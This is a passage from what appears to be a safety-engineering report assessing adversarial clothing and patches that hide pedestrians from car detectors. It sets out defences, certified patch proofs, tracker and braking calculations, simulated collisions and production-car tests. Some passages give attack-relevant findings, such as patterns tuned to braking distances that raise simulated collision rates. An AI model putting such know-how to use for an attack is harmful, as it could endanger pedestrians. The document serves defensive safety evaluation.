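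In the *AdvTiles* results, the clothes hide the wearer better as the camera gets closer, so a car might detect the wearer at 60 metres but fail to detect them at 30. Whether it would still brake depends on how it uses the earlier detections and its other sensors.

People on a crossing usually show the car their side. Early patches that work only from the front would be little use there, but whole outfits can also work from the side. In the rendered test, *AdvTiles* had an attack success rate of 96.1% at 90 degrees and 98.6% at 270 degrees. However, random camouflage scored 49.3% and 48.4% at these angles, so the detector was already weak on side views. Hopefully, a detector trained for driving does better.

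### Claims about a named set of patterns

A manufacturer that wants to use such tests can write a bounded claim about specific garments, for example:

> Version 4.2 of the detector misses at most 7% of adults wearing any one of the eight outfits in the annex, by day and at 10 to 50 metres. This limit holds with 95% confidence for each outfit separately.

If the detector misses nobody, this takes 42 independent encounters per outfit, or 336 in total. The manufacturer would have to film different wearers in different places, from the front, back and side, and use the car's threshold. It would also need to film the same people in ordinary clothes to tell whether a failure comes from the pattern or from the distance.

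The annex should contain the outfits that work best against this detector, including some that the manufacturer has generated using it. The 86.2% for *AdvTiles* is an average over several detectors, but a manufacturer needs the figure for its own. It should also look at the result for the outfit that hides people best, because an informed attacker would wear that one.

Repeating the tests would also show whether a new version of the detector is more vulnerable than the last one. But the claim goes out of date quickly. If the annex had contained only the 2019 patch, the developer of the YOLOv5 detector in the *AdvTiles* comparison could have reported that the patch had no effect, because the detector missed 12.6% of wearers, no more than with random camouflage. The 2026 camouflage hid 97.5% of wearers from the same detector.

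Adding more outfits doesn't solve this, because an attacker can read in the annex what the manufacturer has tried and compute a different pattern. A weak attack result at long distance gives little reassurance either, because most of these researchers optimised for people a few metres away. *AdvTiles* already cites a 2024 paper on evading pedestrian detectors at "full distance" and a 2026 paper on textures for a flexible range. The manufacturer should therefore compute test patterns for its own camera and the distances at which its car must brake.

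## Whether defences and proofs can close the adversarial claim

Most of the attacks described so far were on undefended detectors. Researchers who build defences think a manufacturer could do much better, and might eventually support a claim like Goal 4 with evidence. They argue that a manufacturer only needs to defend against patterns that people could realistically carry or wear, just as nobody expects a detector to find pedestrians in every conceivable fog. Most attackers won't know which defence a car uses, and defences have improved quickly. For patches of limited size, a manufacturer could replace testing with a proof, which would also cover patterns that nobody has computed yet.

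This case is much stronger for a cardboard square than for a shirt and trousers.

### Four kinds of defence

Many defences clean up the image before it reaches the detector. Segment and Complete (SAC), for example, uses a second neural network trained to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, then extends the marked area to a plausible patch shape and removes it. If somebody holds a printed square in front of their chest, the detector receives an image of a person with a blank square there, and can usually still find them. The defence depends on the second network recognising the patch, and that network can also mistake an ordinary patterned jumper for one.

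Other defences work inside the detector, where a neural network converts an image into a grid of feature vectors, each a list of numbers describing one region. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and vectors at a patch are usually longer than those elsewhere. Feature Norm Clipping (FNC) sets a maximum length. If the maximum is 10 and a patch produces a vector of length 50, FNC shortens it to 10, so the patch can't outweigh the rest of the person.

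Adversarial training changes the detector itself. The developer attacks the network during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is the correct answer, θ is the network's weights, δ is a change the attacker may make, and L measures the detector's error. The inner part is a search for the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting error. The developer has to decide in advance which changes to allow. The most common version allows δ to alter every pixel by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels and excludes patches.

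The most unusual defence adds a computed border around the outside of every camera image. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2022) propose it in *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame*. They develop the border and an adversarial patch in competition, so that the patch gets better at hiding people and the border gets better at making them detectable again. The border is in effect an adversarial pattern that helps the defender. The same finished border works for every image, and the developer doesn't have to retrain the detector.

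### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang and colleagues suspected that such defences looked good partly because researchers tested them on small patches. They first checked this with FNC on photographs of pedestrians. The usual patch has an edge 0.2 times the diagonal of the person's bounding box, so the edge is about 37 cm for someone 1.75 metres tall in a box 60 cm wide.

At this size, the patch reduced the AP of an undefended Faster R-CNN to 37.30%, while FNC kept AP above 53% even against an adaptive patch, meaning one computed with knowledge of the defence. The researchers then enlarged the patch in steps until its edge was 1.5 times as long, or about 56 cm on the same person. FNC still kept AP above 60% against patches computed for the undefended detector, but it gave no significant benefit against the largest adaptive patch. Testing only with patches computed for the undefended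 detector would have missed this failure.

Few people would carry a board that size, but clothes cover even more of the body and attract less attention. The researchers therefore computed one clothing pattern to work against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: undefended, protected by FNC, and adversarially trained. In the filmed test described at the start, two people turned in circles wearing a shirt and trousers with this pattern. The researchers took frames at even intervals as the test set and marked the true boxes by hand. All the published percentages are multiples of 1/128, so there were probably 128 frames, 64 of each person.

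The table gives the ASR of this single set of clothes, and of another set computed only on the undefended detector.

| Defence | What it does | Clothes computed on the undefended detector | Single set for several defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| LGS | Mutes areas with abrupt colour changes | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| IDBD | Filters areas with very irregular pixels | 25.00% | 69.53% |
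| Jedi | Paints over areas with very irregular pixels | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| SAC | Finds and removes patches with a trained network | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained network | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Limits the length of feature vectors | 95.31% | 98.44% |
| APE | Limits feature values in suspicious areas | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| UDF | Adds the protective frame | 72.66% | 81.25% |
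| Adversarial training | Trains on faint noise | 5.47% | 64.84% |

(The abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector. The results table gives 96.09%, which is 123 frames out of 128.)

SAC and NAPGuard scored exactly the same as no defence on these two sets of clothes and on two others. Their networks had learned to find patches and probably didn't recognise a whole outfit as one. SAC also reduced AP from 88.52% to 48.46% on rendered images of people wearing random, harmless patterns, presumably because it removed parts of their clothes. A car using SAC would therefore be worse at detecting people in patterned clothes, without being any better at detecting people in adversarial clothes.

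An adversarially trained detector missed the wearer in only 7 of 128 frames when the clothes were computed on the undefended detector. That is below SMIRK's 7% limit, although a sample this small would support a limit of only about 10%, even if the frames were independent. A manufacturer might well have reported this as a success. When the researchers computed clothes for the adversarially trained detector itself, the attack success rate was 76.56%. A robustness result therefore means little without a statement of whether the attacker knew the defence.

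The researchers computed patterns only against FNC and adversarial training. The other seven defences failed against clothes that nobody had designed to beat them, so an adaptive attack on each would probably be even more effective.

The test also has limits that favour the attack, besides the small number of wearers and the general-purpose training of the detectors. Most defences did best when the wearer stood sideways, as people on a crossing usually do, but from the front the ASR was above 80% for every defence. The clothes also became less effective with distance against most defences, but the ASR averaged over all angles stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested. Adversarial training did worse further away, probably because adversarially trained detectors are weak on small figures, which is a serious drawback in a car.

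Similar problems occur outside person detection. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, Meyers (2025) finds that common robustness measures are poor predictors of performance under real attack, and that attackers can often generate adversarial inputs with little computation, which gives them an advantage over defenders.

### Defences designed with clothing in mind

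*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of adversarial training against physical attacks. It was published in June 2025, four months before the clothing test, but was not among the nine defences tested. During training, the method places a patch at a random position near the middle of about half of the labelled objects. It divides the patch into 64 squares and alters only the 32 where changes would most increase the detector's error. It also adds faint noise to the whole image.

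The noise was essential. A detector trained on patches alone had an AP of 1.6% and 0.8% against two kinds of adversarial clothing, hardly better than no defence. Doubling the patches' edge length lowered AP against one of the clothing patterns from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that a large patch destroys so much of the object that the network has too little left to learn from. If they are right, a developer can't simply train on full-body patterns of unlimited strength.

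*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) combines adversarial training with masking. Its method, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into details of different sizes. Computed patterns usually have stronger contrasts than ordinary surfaces at most of these sizes, so ASD blurs every area where the contrast exceeds a threshold. The image then goes to a detector trained on faint noise, which is meant to ignore patterns too weak to be blurred.

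The table shows Faster R-CNN's AP on people under adaptive attack. The two sets of researchers used nearly the same setup.

| Defence | No attack | Cardboard patch, 2019 | Repeating texture, 2022 | Camouflage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| ASD with training on faint noise | 96.1% | 88.0% | 70.1% | 54.6% |

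These are large improvements, and the defences barely reduce accuracy on these photographs when there is no attack. Both groups tried adaptive attacks. Since PBCAT only changes the network's weights, Li and colleagues could compute patterns on it directly. Zhang, Chang and colleagues tried three approaches. The first computed a pattern through the whole defended system, the second penalised patterns with strong contrasts, and the third restricted the pattern to a narrow range of brightness so that ASD wouldn't blur it. The second worked best on the cardboard patch but still left an AP of 88%. Without adversarial training, the third reduced AP to 58.78%, so ASD needs both of its parts.

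Even so, these detectors fall far short of SMIRK's braking requirement, which allows only one false alarm per thousand images. On the smoothed precision-recall curve that benchmarks normally use, a detector that finds 93% of people with a precision of P has an AP of at least 0.93 × P. The AP of 70.1% for the 2022 texture therefore means that at most 75% of the detector's boxes could be correct if it found 93% of the people wearing it. For the camouflage, the limit is 59%.

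The attacks may also have been too weak. In the October 2025 test, a clothing pattern whose pixels could be set freely reduced an adversarially trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of 5.97%. The two clothing patterns in the table left a similar detector with an AP of 30% to 40%, because one had to repeat and the other had to look like camouflage. Neither group tested its new defence against the freer pattern. The 2026 paper's stated reason is that no unconstrained clothing attack exists, although its first author also led the 2025 test, which used one.

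The theoretical argument for ASD also has a gap. The researchers prove that a small change to the pixels produces only small wavelet contrasts, but they then rely on the converse, that a pattern with small contrasts must be a small change to the pixels, which is false. Dyeing a black shirt white changes its pixels by almost the full brightness range but adds no contrast within the shirt. ASD also converts the image to greyscale before measuring contrast, so it would miss a pattern of red and green areas with equal brightness. The adaptive attacks could have found such patterns and apparently didn't, so the gap may not matter much in practice, but the proof doesn't rule these patterns out.

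For physical evidence, both groups reused older videos of people in adversarial clothing. ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 100% on 192 frames of each garment, but adversarial training alone already scored 99% and 100%, and the designers had computed the clothes against an undefended Faster R-CNN. The 2025 clothing test had shown that such results mean little, since the same kind of detector failed against clothes made for it. A proper test would require printing clothes computed against ASD or PBCAT and filming people wearing them. It would help if an outside group did this, because one Tsinghua University laboratory was involved in the 2025 test, both defences and both clothing patterns.

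ASD also slows the detector. On a desktop graphics card, Faster R-CNN took 22.5 milliseconds per image without it and 56.8 with it, or about 18 images a second. That is too slow for a camera that delivers 30 images a second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each. A simpler version of ASD takes 23.3 milliseconds, but lowers AP against the cardboard patch from the full version's 88% to 79%.

### How a proof against patches works

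All of these results depend on how hard the researchers tried to break their own defences. A certificate avoids this problem because a patch can't affect a result if the program has covered it.

The idea is easiest to follow for image classification. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) uses a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into small tiles and combines information from all of them. It runs the network many times, ignoring a different group of tiles each time, so that wherever a patch of a given size might be, at least one run ignores it completely. If all runs give the same answer, no patch of that size can have changed it, because at least one run gave that answer without using the patch. If the runs disagree, the program warns the user.

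On ImageNet, PatchCensor had a certified accuracy of 67.1% for patches covering 2% of the image, meaning that the answer was correct and all runs agreed for that share of pictures. Its ordinary accuracy was 81.8%, the same as without the defence. So for at least 14.7% of harmless pictures, the network was right but the runs disagreed. A program that warned at every disagreement would have raised a false alarm on these pictures, often enough that a driver would soon switch it off.

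Detection is harder, because an image may contain many people of different sizes and the attacker wants one of them to disappear. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first method with a provable guarantee against such patches. It compares the detector's boxes with the output of a more robust classifier and raises an alert if they don't match. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues designed *ObjectSeeker* (2022), which still reports the hidden object. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and blacks out each side of each line in turn, giving 120 masked copies. It then runs an ordinary detector on the original and every copy, and merges boxes that seem to belong to the same object.

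If somebody wears a printed square on the chest, the program can hide all of it by blacking out everything above a horizontal line at the waist. If the detector can find the person from the legs alone, nothing printed on the square can prevent that detection. The program tries every line, so the square's location doesn't have to be known in advance.

To certify a detection, the tester uses a photograph in which somebody has marked the true boxes, and proceeds as follows.

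1. Fix the shape and size of the patch, for instance a square that covers 1% of the image.
2. List every position the patch could take.
3. For each position, find the masks that cover the patch completely.
4. Run the detector on the copies with those masks. The attacker's choice of pattern can't change these results.
5. If at least one copy for every position gives a good enough box around the person, certify that person.

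Nobody has to compute an attack. The share of all labelled objects that pass is the certified recall.

"Good enough" has a precise meaning here. The program may delete a box from a masked copy if a box from the original image covers more than 60% of it. The attacker may control that other box, so the tester has to make sure that it would also touch the person. The condition is

(0.6 × area of the box − area of the box outside the person) / area of the person > T

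Suppose the person covers 10,000 pixels and the box 4,000, of which 500 lie outside the person. The result is (2,400 − 500) / 10,000 = 0.19, so some box in the final output will cover at least 19% of the person. Xiang and colleagues set T to 0 for their main results, so any box that touches the person counts. Ordinary tests require an IoU above 0.5. A box around half the street would satisfy the certificate, but it would fail an ordinary test and Gauerhof and colleagues' requirement to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position.

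### Certified rates and running time

Xiang and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard on two general photograph collections, VOC and COCO, using the same detector, YOLOR, and a single square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the detectors to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% in COCO without an attack. ObjectSeeker also guarantees the type of object, which DetectorGuard doesn't.

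| Dataset and method | AP without attack | Certified recall, patch far from the object | Patch near the object | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, no defence | 94.3% | | | |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, no defence | 70.3% | | | |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

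Patches near the object or far from it also matter for driving, since an attacker could stick one on a wall or a parked van. Certified recall for these positions hardly changes as the patch grows from 1% to 10% of the image, but it falls for a patch on the object. The last column, which has the lowest figures, applies to a pedestrian who carries a patch or wears a printed shirt.

DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 5.2% of clean VOC images and 2.4% of clean COCO images. At 30 images a second, a 2.4% rate would produce about one false alert every 1.4 seconds. ObjectSeeker raises no alerts, but it must run the detector 121 times per image. The researchers report that eight graphics processors and further optimisation reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds per image, or 25 images a second. A car would need all this hardware for a single camera.

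If the attacker may use two patches, the program has to combine masks in pairs. With the standard 120 masks, this produces up to 7,260 masked copies. Xiang and colleagues demonstrated a version of this on only 200 photographs.

These results are from 2022. Today's better detectors would probably raise the certified recall, since they should cope better with partly covered people. But in June 2025, Li and colleagues still considered certified methods too slow and limited to very small changes. They were referring mainly to certificates against faint noise, so this is only indirect evidence about patches.

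### The claim a certificate supports

In words, ObjectSeeker's result for patches on the object in VOC is:

For 18.0% of the labelled objects in these test photographs, ObjectSeeker will report a box of the right type that touches the object, no matter what single square pattern an attacker adds or where, as long as the pattern covers at most 1% of the image.

This guarantee is much stronger than an attack success rate because it covers patterns that nobody has computed yet. It needs no confidence level if it is limited to these photographs. However, it does not cover two patches, a larger patch or other photographs.

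The other 82% of objects include the 20% of objects that the detector would have missed without any attack. For the rest, the proof failed, but an attacker might fail too. The certified recall is therefore a lower limit on how many objects the detector finds under the worst possible attack, and the recall under any particular attack is an upper limit. If a detector has a certified recall of 18% and the strongest known patch leaves it with 50%, its worst-case recall is between those two figures. Stronger attacks and better proofs can only narrow that range. A manufacturer could prove the claim for patches of a given size by raising the lower limit to 93%.

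Certificates also make statistics usable again, because a tester who can't sample an attacker's patterns can still sample encounters with pedestrians and count those for which a proof exists. If a manufacturer films 1,000 independent encounters and fails to certify at most 56, the same binomial limit as for fog lets it claim with 95% confidence that in at least 93% of such encounters, no permitted patch can hide the pedestrian. An attacker can still choose where to stand and might prefer a distance at which proofs usually fail, so the manufacturer would need a separate claim for each distance.

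This is the best argument that part of Goal 4 can be closed. The open goal would become a bounded claim supported by ordinary evidence, and only a high enough certified recall would be missing.

### From a patch to an outfit

A limit on patch size expressed as a share of the image doesn't suit a car. Suppose the camera image is 1280 by 960 pixels, and a person appears 210 pixels tall at 20 metres and 84 pixels tall at 50 metres. A square covering 1% of the image is 111 pixels wide. Beyond about 38 metres it is taller than the person, and nobody can prove that a detector will find a person the patch could cover completely. A 40 cm cardboard square takes up 0.19% of the image at 20 metres and 0.03% at 50 metres. A manufacturer should therefore define the patch in centimetres and calculate its size in the image for each distance.

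The mask lines would also have to be closer together. Thirty horizontal lines on this image are 31 pixels apart. If the 40 cm square is on the chest and its lower edge is a metre above the ground, the visible part of the person below it is 120 pixels high at 20 metres. At least one suitable line leaves 89 or more of these pixels, which is most of the legs. At 50 metres, the part below the square is only 48 pixels high, and the best line may leave as few as 17. Doubling the number of lines would leave more of the person visible but would also double the number of detector runs.

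More lines or a faster computer wouldn't make masking work against clothing, because every mask that removes the whole pattern also removes nearly all of the person. A shirt and trousers leave only the head, hands and shoes uncovered, so a single mask must black out everything below the neck or everything above the ankles. With the first mask, the detector would have to recognise a pedestrian at 20 metres from a head about 30 pixels high. Zhou and colleagues' outfit included a hat, which would leave even less.

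Xiang and colleagues exclude patches that cover the whole object because, they argue, not even a human can detect something completely invisible. This is reasonable for a board held in front of somebody, but not for clothes. A driver can easily see a person in a printed suit, because the pattern changes the colours of the body but not its outline, its height or the way it walks. Masking the suit removes this information along with the pattern. The proof also has to cover attackers who can put any image on the masked area, including a picture of an empty road. Real clothes can't do that reliably, since the wearer moves and the background changes.

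A useful certificate for clothing would need a threat model in which the attacker controls the colours of the cloth but not the shape of the body. The proof would have to show that the detector finds the person from the shape alone. None of the methods described here attempts this, so the evidence on clothing still comes from attacks. The 2025 test shows how much these attacks depend on what the attacker knows about the defence.

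## Whether detector failures stop the vehicle from braking

A missed detection endangers a pedestrian only if the car then fails to brake in time, and the car has more images, other software and often other sensors to prevent that. Some engineers therefore think detector tests exaggerate the danger from printed patterns. The best evidence for this concerns traffic signs. Tests with pedestrians are less reassuring, and the worst results on real cars involved no attacker.

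### From a missed frame to the brakes

The detector usually passes its results to a tracker, a program that links the boxes from successive images into one person's path. The tracker starts a track only after several detections in a row, to filter out false alarms, and deletes it after a certain number of misses in a row. A planner then compares the tracks with the car's path and decides whether to brake. Once a track exists, a single missed frame does not affect that decision, so a requirement can allow one miss in five frames.

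How long a pattern has to work depends on the distance the car needs to stop:

distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes take hold and a is the deceleration. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses a deceleration of 3.4 m/s² for ordinary safe braking and 6.0 m/s² for maximum braking. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and assuming a half-second delay, the car needs 35 metres to stop at the ordinary rate and 23 metres at the maximum.

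Suppose also that the detector would normally find a pedestrian 50 metres away. The car can still stop if it notices the person anywhere between 50 and 23 metres. To prevent that, a pattern has to hide the person over those 27 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 58 images in that time. If the car notices the person only at 15 metres, it still hits them, but at about 35 km/h instead of 50.

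The pattern doesn't have to hide the wearer in all 58 images, because the tracker ignores isolated detections. Wang, Luo and colleagues list the settings of three trackers, two of them from the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware.

| Tracker | Detections in a row to start a track | Misses in a row to delete it | Road covered during those misses at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 2.3 m |
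| Apollo | 4 | 6 | 2.8 m |
| Research tracker | 4 | 40 | 18.5 m |

Zhou and colleagues' outfit hid its wearer in 86% of frames on real video. At that rate, if frames are independent and the car has no track at 50 metres, the chance of four detections in a row somewhere in the 58 frames is about 2%. With Autoware's setting of three in a row, it is about 12%. Requiring several detections in a row reduces false alarms, but it also discards most of the detections that could have saved the wearer. Real detections come in clusters, so the true chances are probably higher.

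The number of misses matters if the detector found the person further away, where the pattern was too small to work. If the pattern takes effect at 50 metres, Apollo's settings allow the track to disappear within the next 3 metres. The research tracker would still have the track at 35 metres, where the car starts to brake gently. However, this tracker also keeps tracks of people who have left the road, or who were never there, for 1.3 seconds, and the car may brake for them.

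### Whole driving systems in simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car drive past the stop line. They printed the attacked signs, filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found each sign in each stretch. They then ran a driving system in a simulator and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates.

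The attacks hid the signs in about 45% of frames on average, but in the main test the car never passed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40, 48 or 56 km/h). The attacks did not work well at the distances where the car had to detect a sign to stop in time. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to brake, and YOLOv3 still detected one of the attacked signs in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

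This result depends on the vehicle. In a further test at 35 mph with gentle braking, the strongest existing attack on YOLOv5 made the car pass the line in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, the car never passed the line. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks, computing the patterns mainly for the distances between the first detection and the last chance to brake. This raised the share of runs in which the car passed the line by about 70 percentage points on average.

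They also tested pedestrians, using Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt and a redesigned version. This time they inserted the patterns digitally into real videos. The table shows the share of ten simulated runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original pattern and then with the redesigned one.

| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 20% → 50% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 70% |
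| 48 km/h | 100% → 100% | 50% → 100% | 10% → 80% |
| 56 km/h | 100% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 60% → 90% |

The average collision rate was 47% with the original pattern and 82% with the redesigned one. The original T-shirt attack caused collisions without any adjustment to the car, while the original stop-sign attacks had failed, so the sign results are not a good reason to dismiss the risk from clothing.

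The table has no column for an ordinary shirt, which is a weakness. YOLOv2 failed to detect even unaltered stop signs beyond 20 metres, so the simulated car might have hit some of these pedestrians whatever they wore. The YOLOv5 column is more convincing. At 40 km/h the car avoided the person in the original shirt in all ten runs but hit the person in the redesigned one in seven, so the change in pattern must have caused the collisions.

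The simulation also simplifies the car, which relies on camera detections alone, and the attacker knows the detector. Deleting detections independently for each frame makes long runs of both misses and detections rarer than they are on a real road, so this simplification could raise or lower the collision rate. Wang, Luo and colleagues say the effect on real driving systems is unclear.

In other simulations, attacks often fail once the whole system is running. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) put a flower pattern on pedestrians' shirts to make a detector see a stop sign. They wanted to make the car stop unnecessarily, rather than hide a pedestrian from it. One pedestrian wearing the pattern failed to stop the car in all ten runs, because a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern stopped the car in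 up to 50% of runs when they walked along with it, but never when they stood still.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also criticise an earlier simulated attack in which patterned clothing made a car speed up and hit the wearer. The pedestrian in that test stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car, which gave the camera an unusually good view of the pattern.

*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods for driving systems, recommends that industry use simulated tests of this kind, optimising patterns on pedestrians' clothing to expose unsafe behaviour. Practitioners consulted for the review doubted the realism of another method, which alters pixels across the whole camera image.

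### Tests on production cars

The largest test of physical attacks on cars that people can buy used traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from leading brands and tested them with stop signs and 25 mph signs carrying adversarial patterns. They computed the patterns on public detectors. Three attack methods, two detectors and the signs each car could recognise gave 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times.

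The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against one car's stop-sign function, it worked every time. The average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. However, both successful attacks did better on that car than their original papers had reported, so a commercial system can also be weaker than an academic one.

Part of the explanation is that some cars store the signs they detect. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it, and waited for up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars kept the sign and its position in memory until they had passed the place. A hiding attack on such a car fails if the car detects the sign even once, briefly. When the calculation included this memory, attacks that had seemed to work 50% to 90% of the time worked at most 6.6% of the time, even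 when the attacker knew the detector.

Pedestrians benefit less from this design because, unlike signs, they move. A car that stored their positions for a minute would keep braking for empty road. A pedestrian system could reasonably store a position for a second or two, about as long as the research tracker does.

The tests also took place at 5 mph (8 km/h) on a sunny rooftop car park, which gave the car many more frames in which to detect the sign than it would have at 50 km/h. An attack that fails three times in a row could still work up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence, although the failure of 28 combinations is harder to explain by chance. None of the tests involved people. The studies that tested adversarial clothing against a whole driving system all used simulation, so they don't show whether a production car would stop for a person wearing it.

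### Radar that waits for the camera

Radar measures reflected radio waves and laser scanners measure reflected light, so a printed pattern that alters only a shirt's colours should hardly affect them. This is the strongest argument that a vehicle can withstand adversarial clothing. Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest cross-checking pedestrian detections with a laser scanner, but they don't regard this as a fundamental defence and cite earlier work on objects invisible to both cameras and laser scanners.

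How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines the results. Suppose the camera misses a person in adversarial clothing on 85% of approaches and the radar misses 10% of all pedestrians, independently of the clothes. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car misses the person on 8.5% of approaches. If both have to agree, it misses the person on 86.5%, slightly more than with the camera alone.

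SMIRK brakes only when its camera and radar agree, so a pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera prevents braking even if the radar detects them. Designers require agreement because radar also picks up harmless objects, and braking suddenly for them is dangerous.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a newer braking system that divides the work between its sensors in a similar way. Its developers staged 33 threat scenarios at 20 to 30 km/h, some with pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, and three scenarios in which the car should not brake. Varying the obstacle and its movement is a sensible way to test the combination of sensors. A manufacturer that wanted to count the radar as a defence against adversarial patterns would also have to run tests with pedestrians wearing them.

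### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, has tested real cars with clothing meant to make people easier to see. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crossing at night. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket over black clothes, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The lighting on the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

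The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The rate was 84% for the CR-V, 88% for the CX-5 and 2% for the Forester (one of 53 trials). These rates include trials in which the car braked but still hit the mannequin. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the results by garment as average speed reductions with low beams, so any figure below 100% means at least one collision.

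| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

The Forester stopped completely in every condition except strips at 10 lux, where its average reduction was 82%.

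The CX-5 gives the clearest comparison. On a crossing lit to 20 lux, it slowed by 84% when the mannequin wore plain black clothes, but it did not slow when the same clothes had reflective strips. Strips on moving joints help human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the cars detected separate pieces instead of a whole body, but they couldn't establish the cause, and headlight glare on the sensor might also explain the result.

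Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that often failed did so despite having radar. The tests can't show whether the radar also missed the mannequin or the car relied on the camera instead.

The tests had no attacker, and road workers wear similar strips to protect themselves. A security team would have no reason to look at a reflective jacket, so the problem belongs to safety engineering, as a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448. Reflective clothing is also far easier to cover in a safety case than a computed pattern, because a manufacturer can estimate how many people wear it at night, film them and state a miss rate. The woman in the patterned coat is a harder case only because such coats are rare and new.

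The failure is also a reason to doubt a safety case that treats computed patterns as the only unsolved clothing problem, because strips are a simple, regular pattern that nobody optimised. But the Forester's results show that this weakness isn't inevitable in a production car. The Forester had one collision in 53 trials. Even if those trials were independent, the upper limit on its collision rate would be almost 9%, which is too high to support a claim of at most 7%. The trials weren't independent, because they were repeated runs with one mannequin.

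The study was small, with three cars and up to three trials per condition, fewer when the results were consistent. The mannequin wore the strips on black clothing, while workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. Kidd and Spivey leave it to future research whether the brighter material would help.

### Cars that don't notice the fog

Excluding fog from the ODD works only if the car detects fog and hands control to the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, does this reliably. FSD steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies only on cameras and includes a "degradation detection system" that should warn the driver when visibility is too poor for the cameras.

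NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*). NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis assesses whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

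According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, NHTSA's analysis of Tesla FSD covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents in sun glare, fog or dust. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has updated its detection of camera degradation since a fatal crash, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine incidents.

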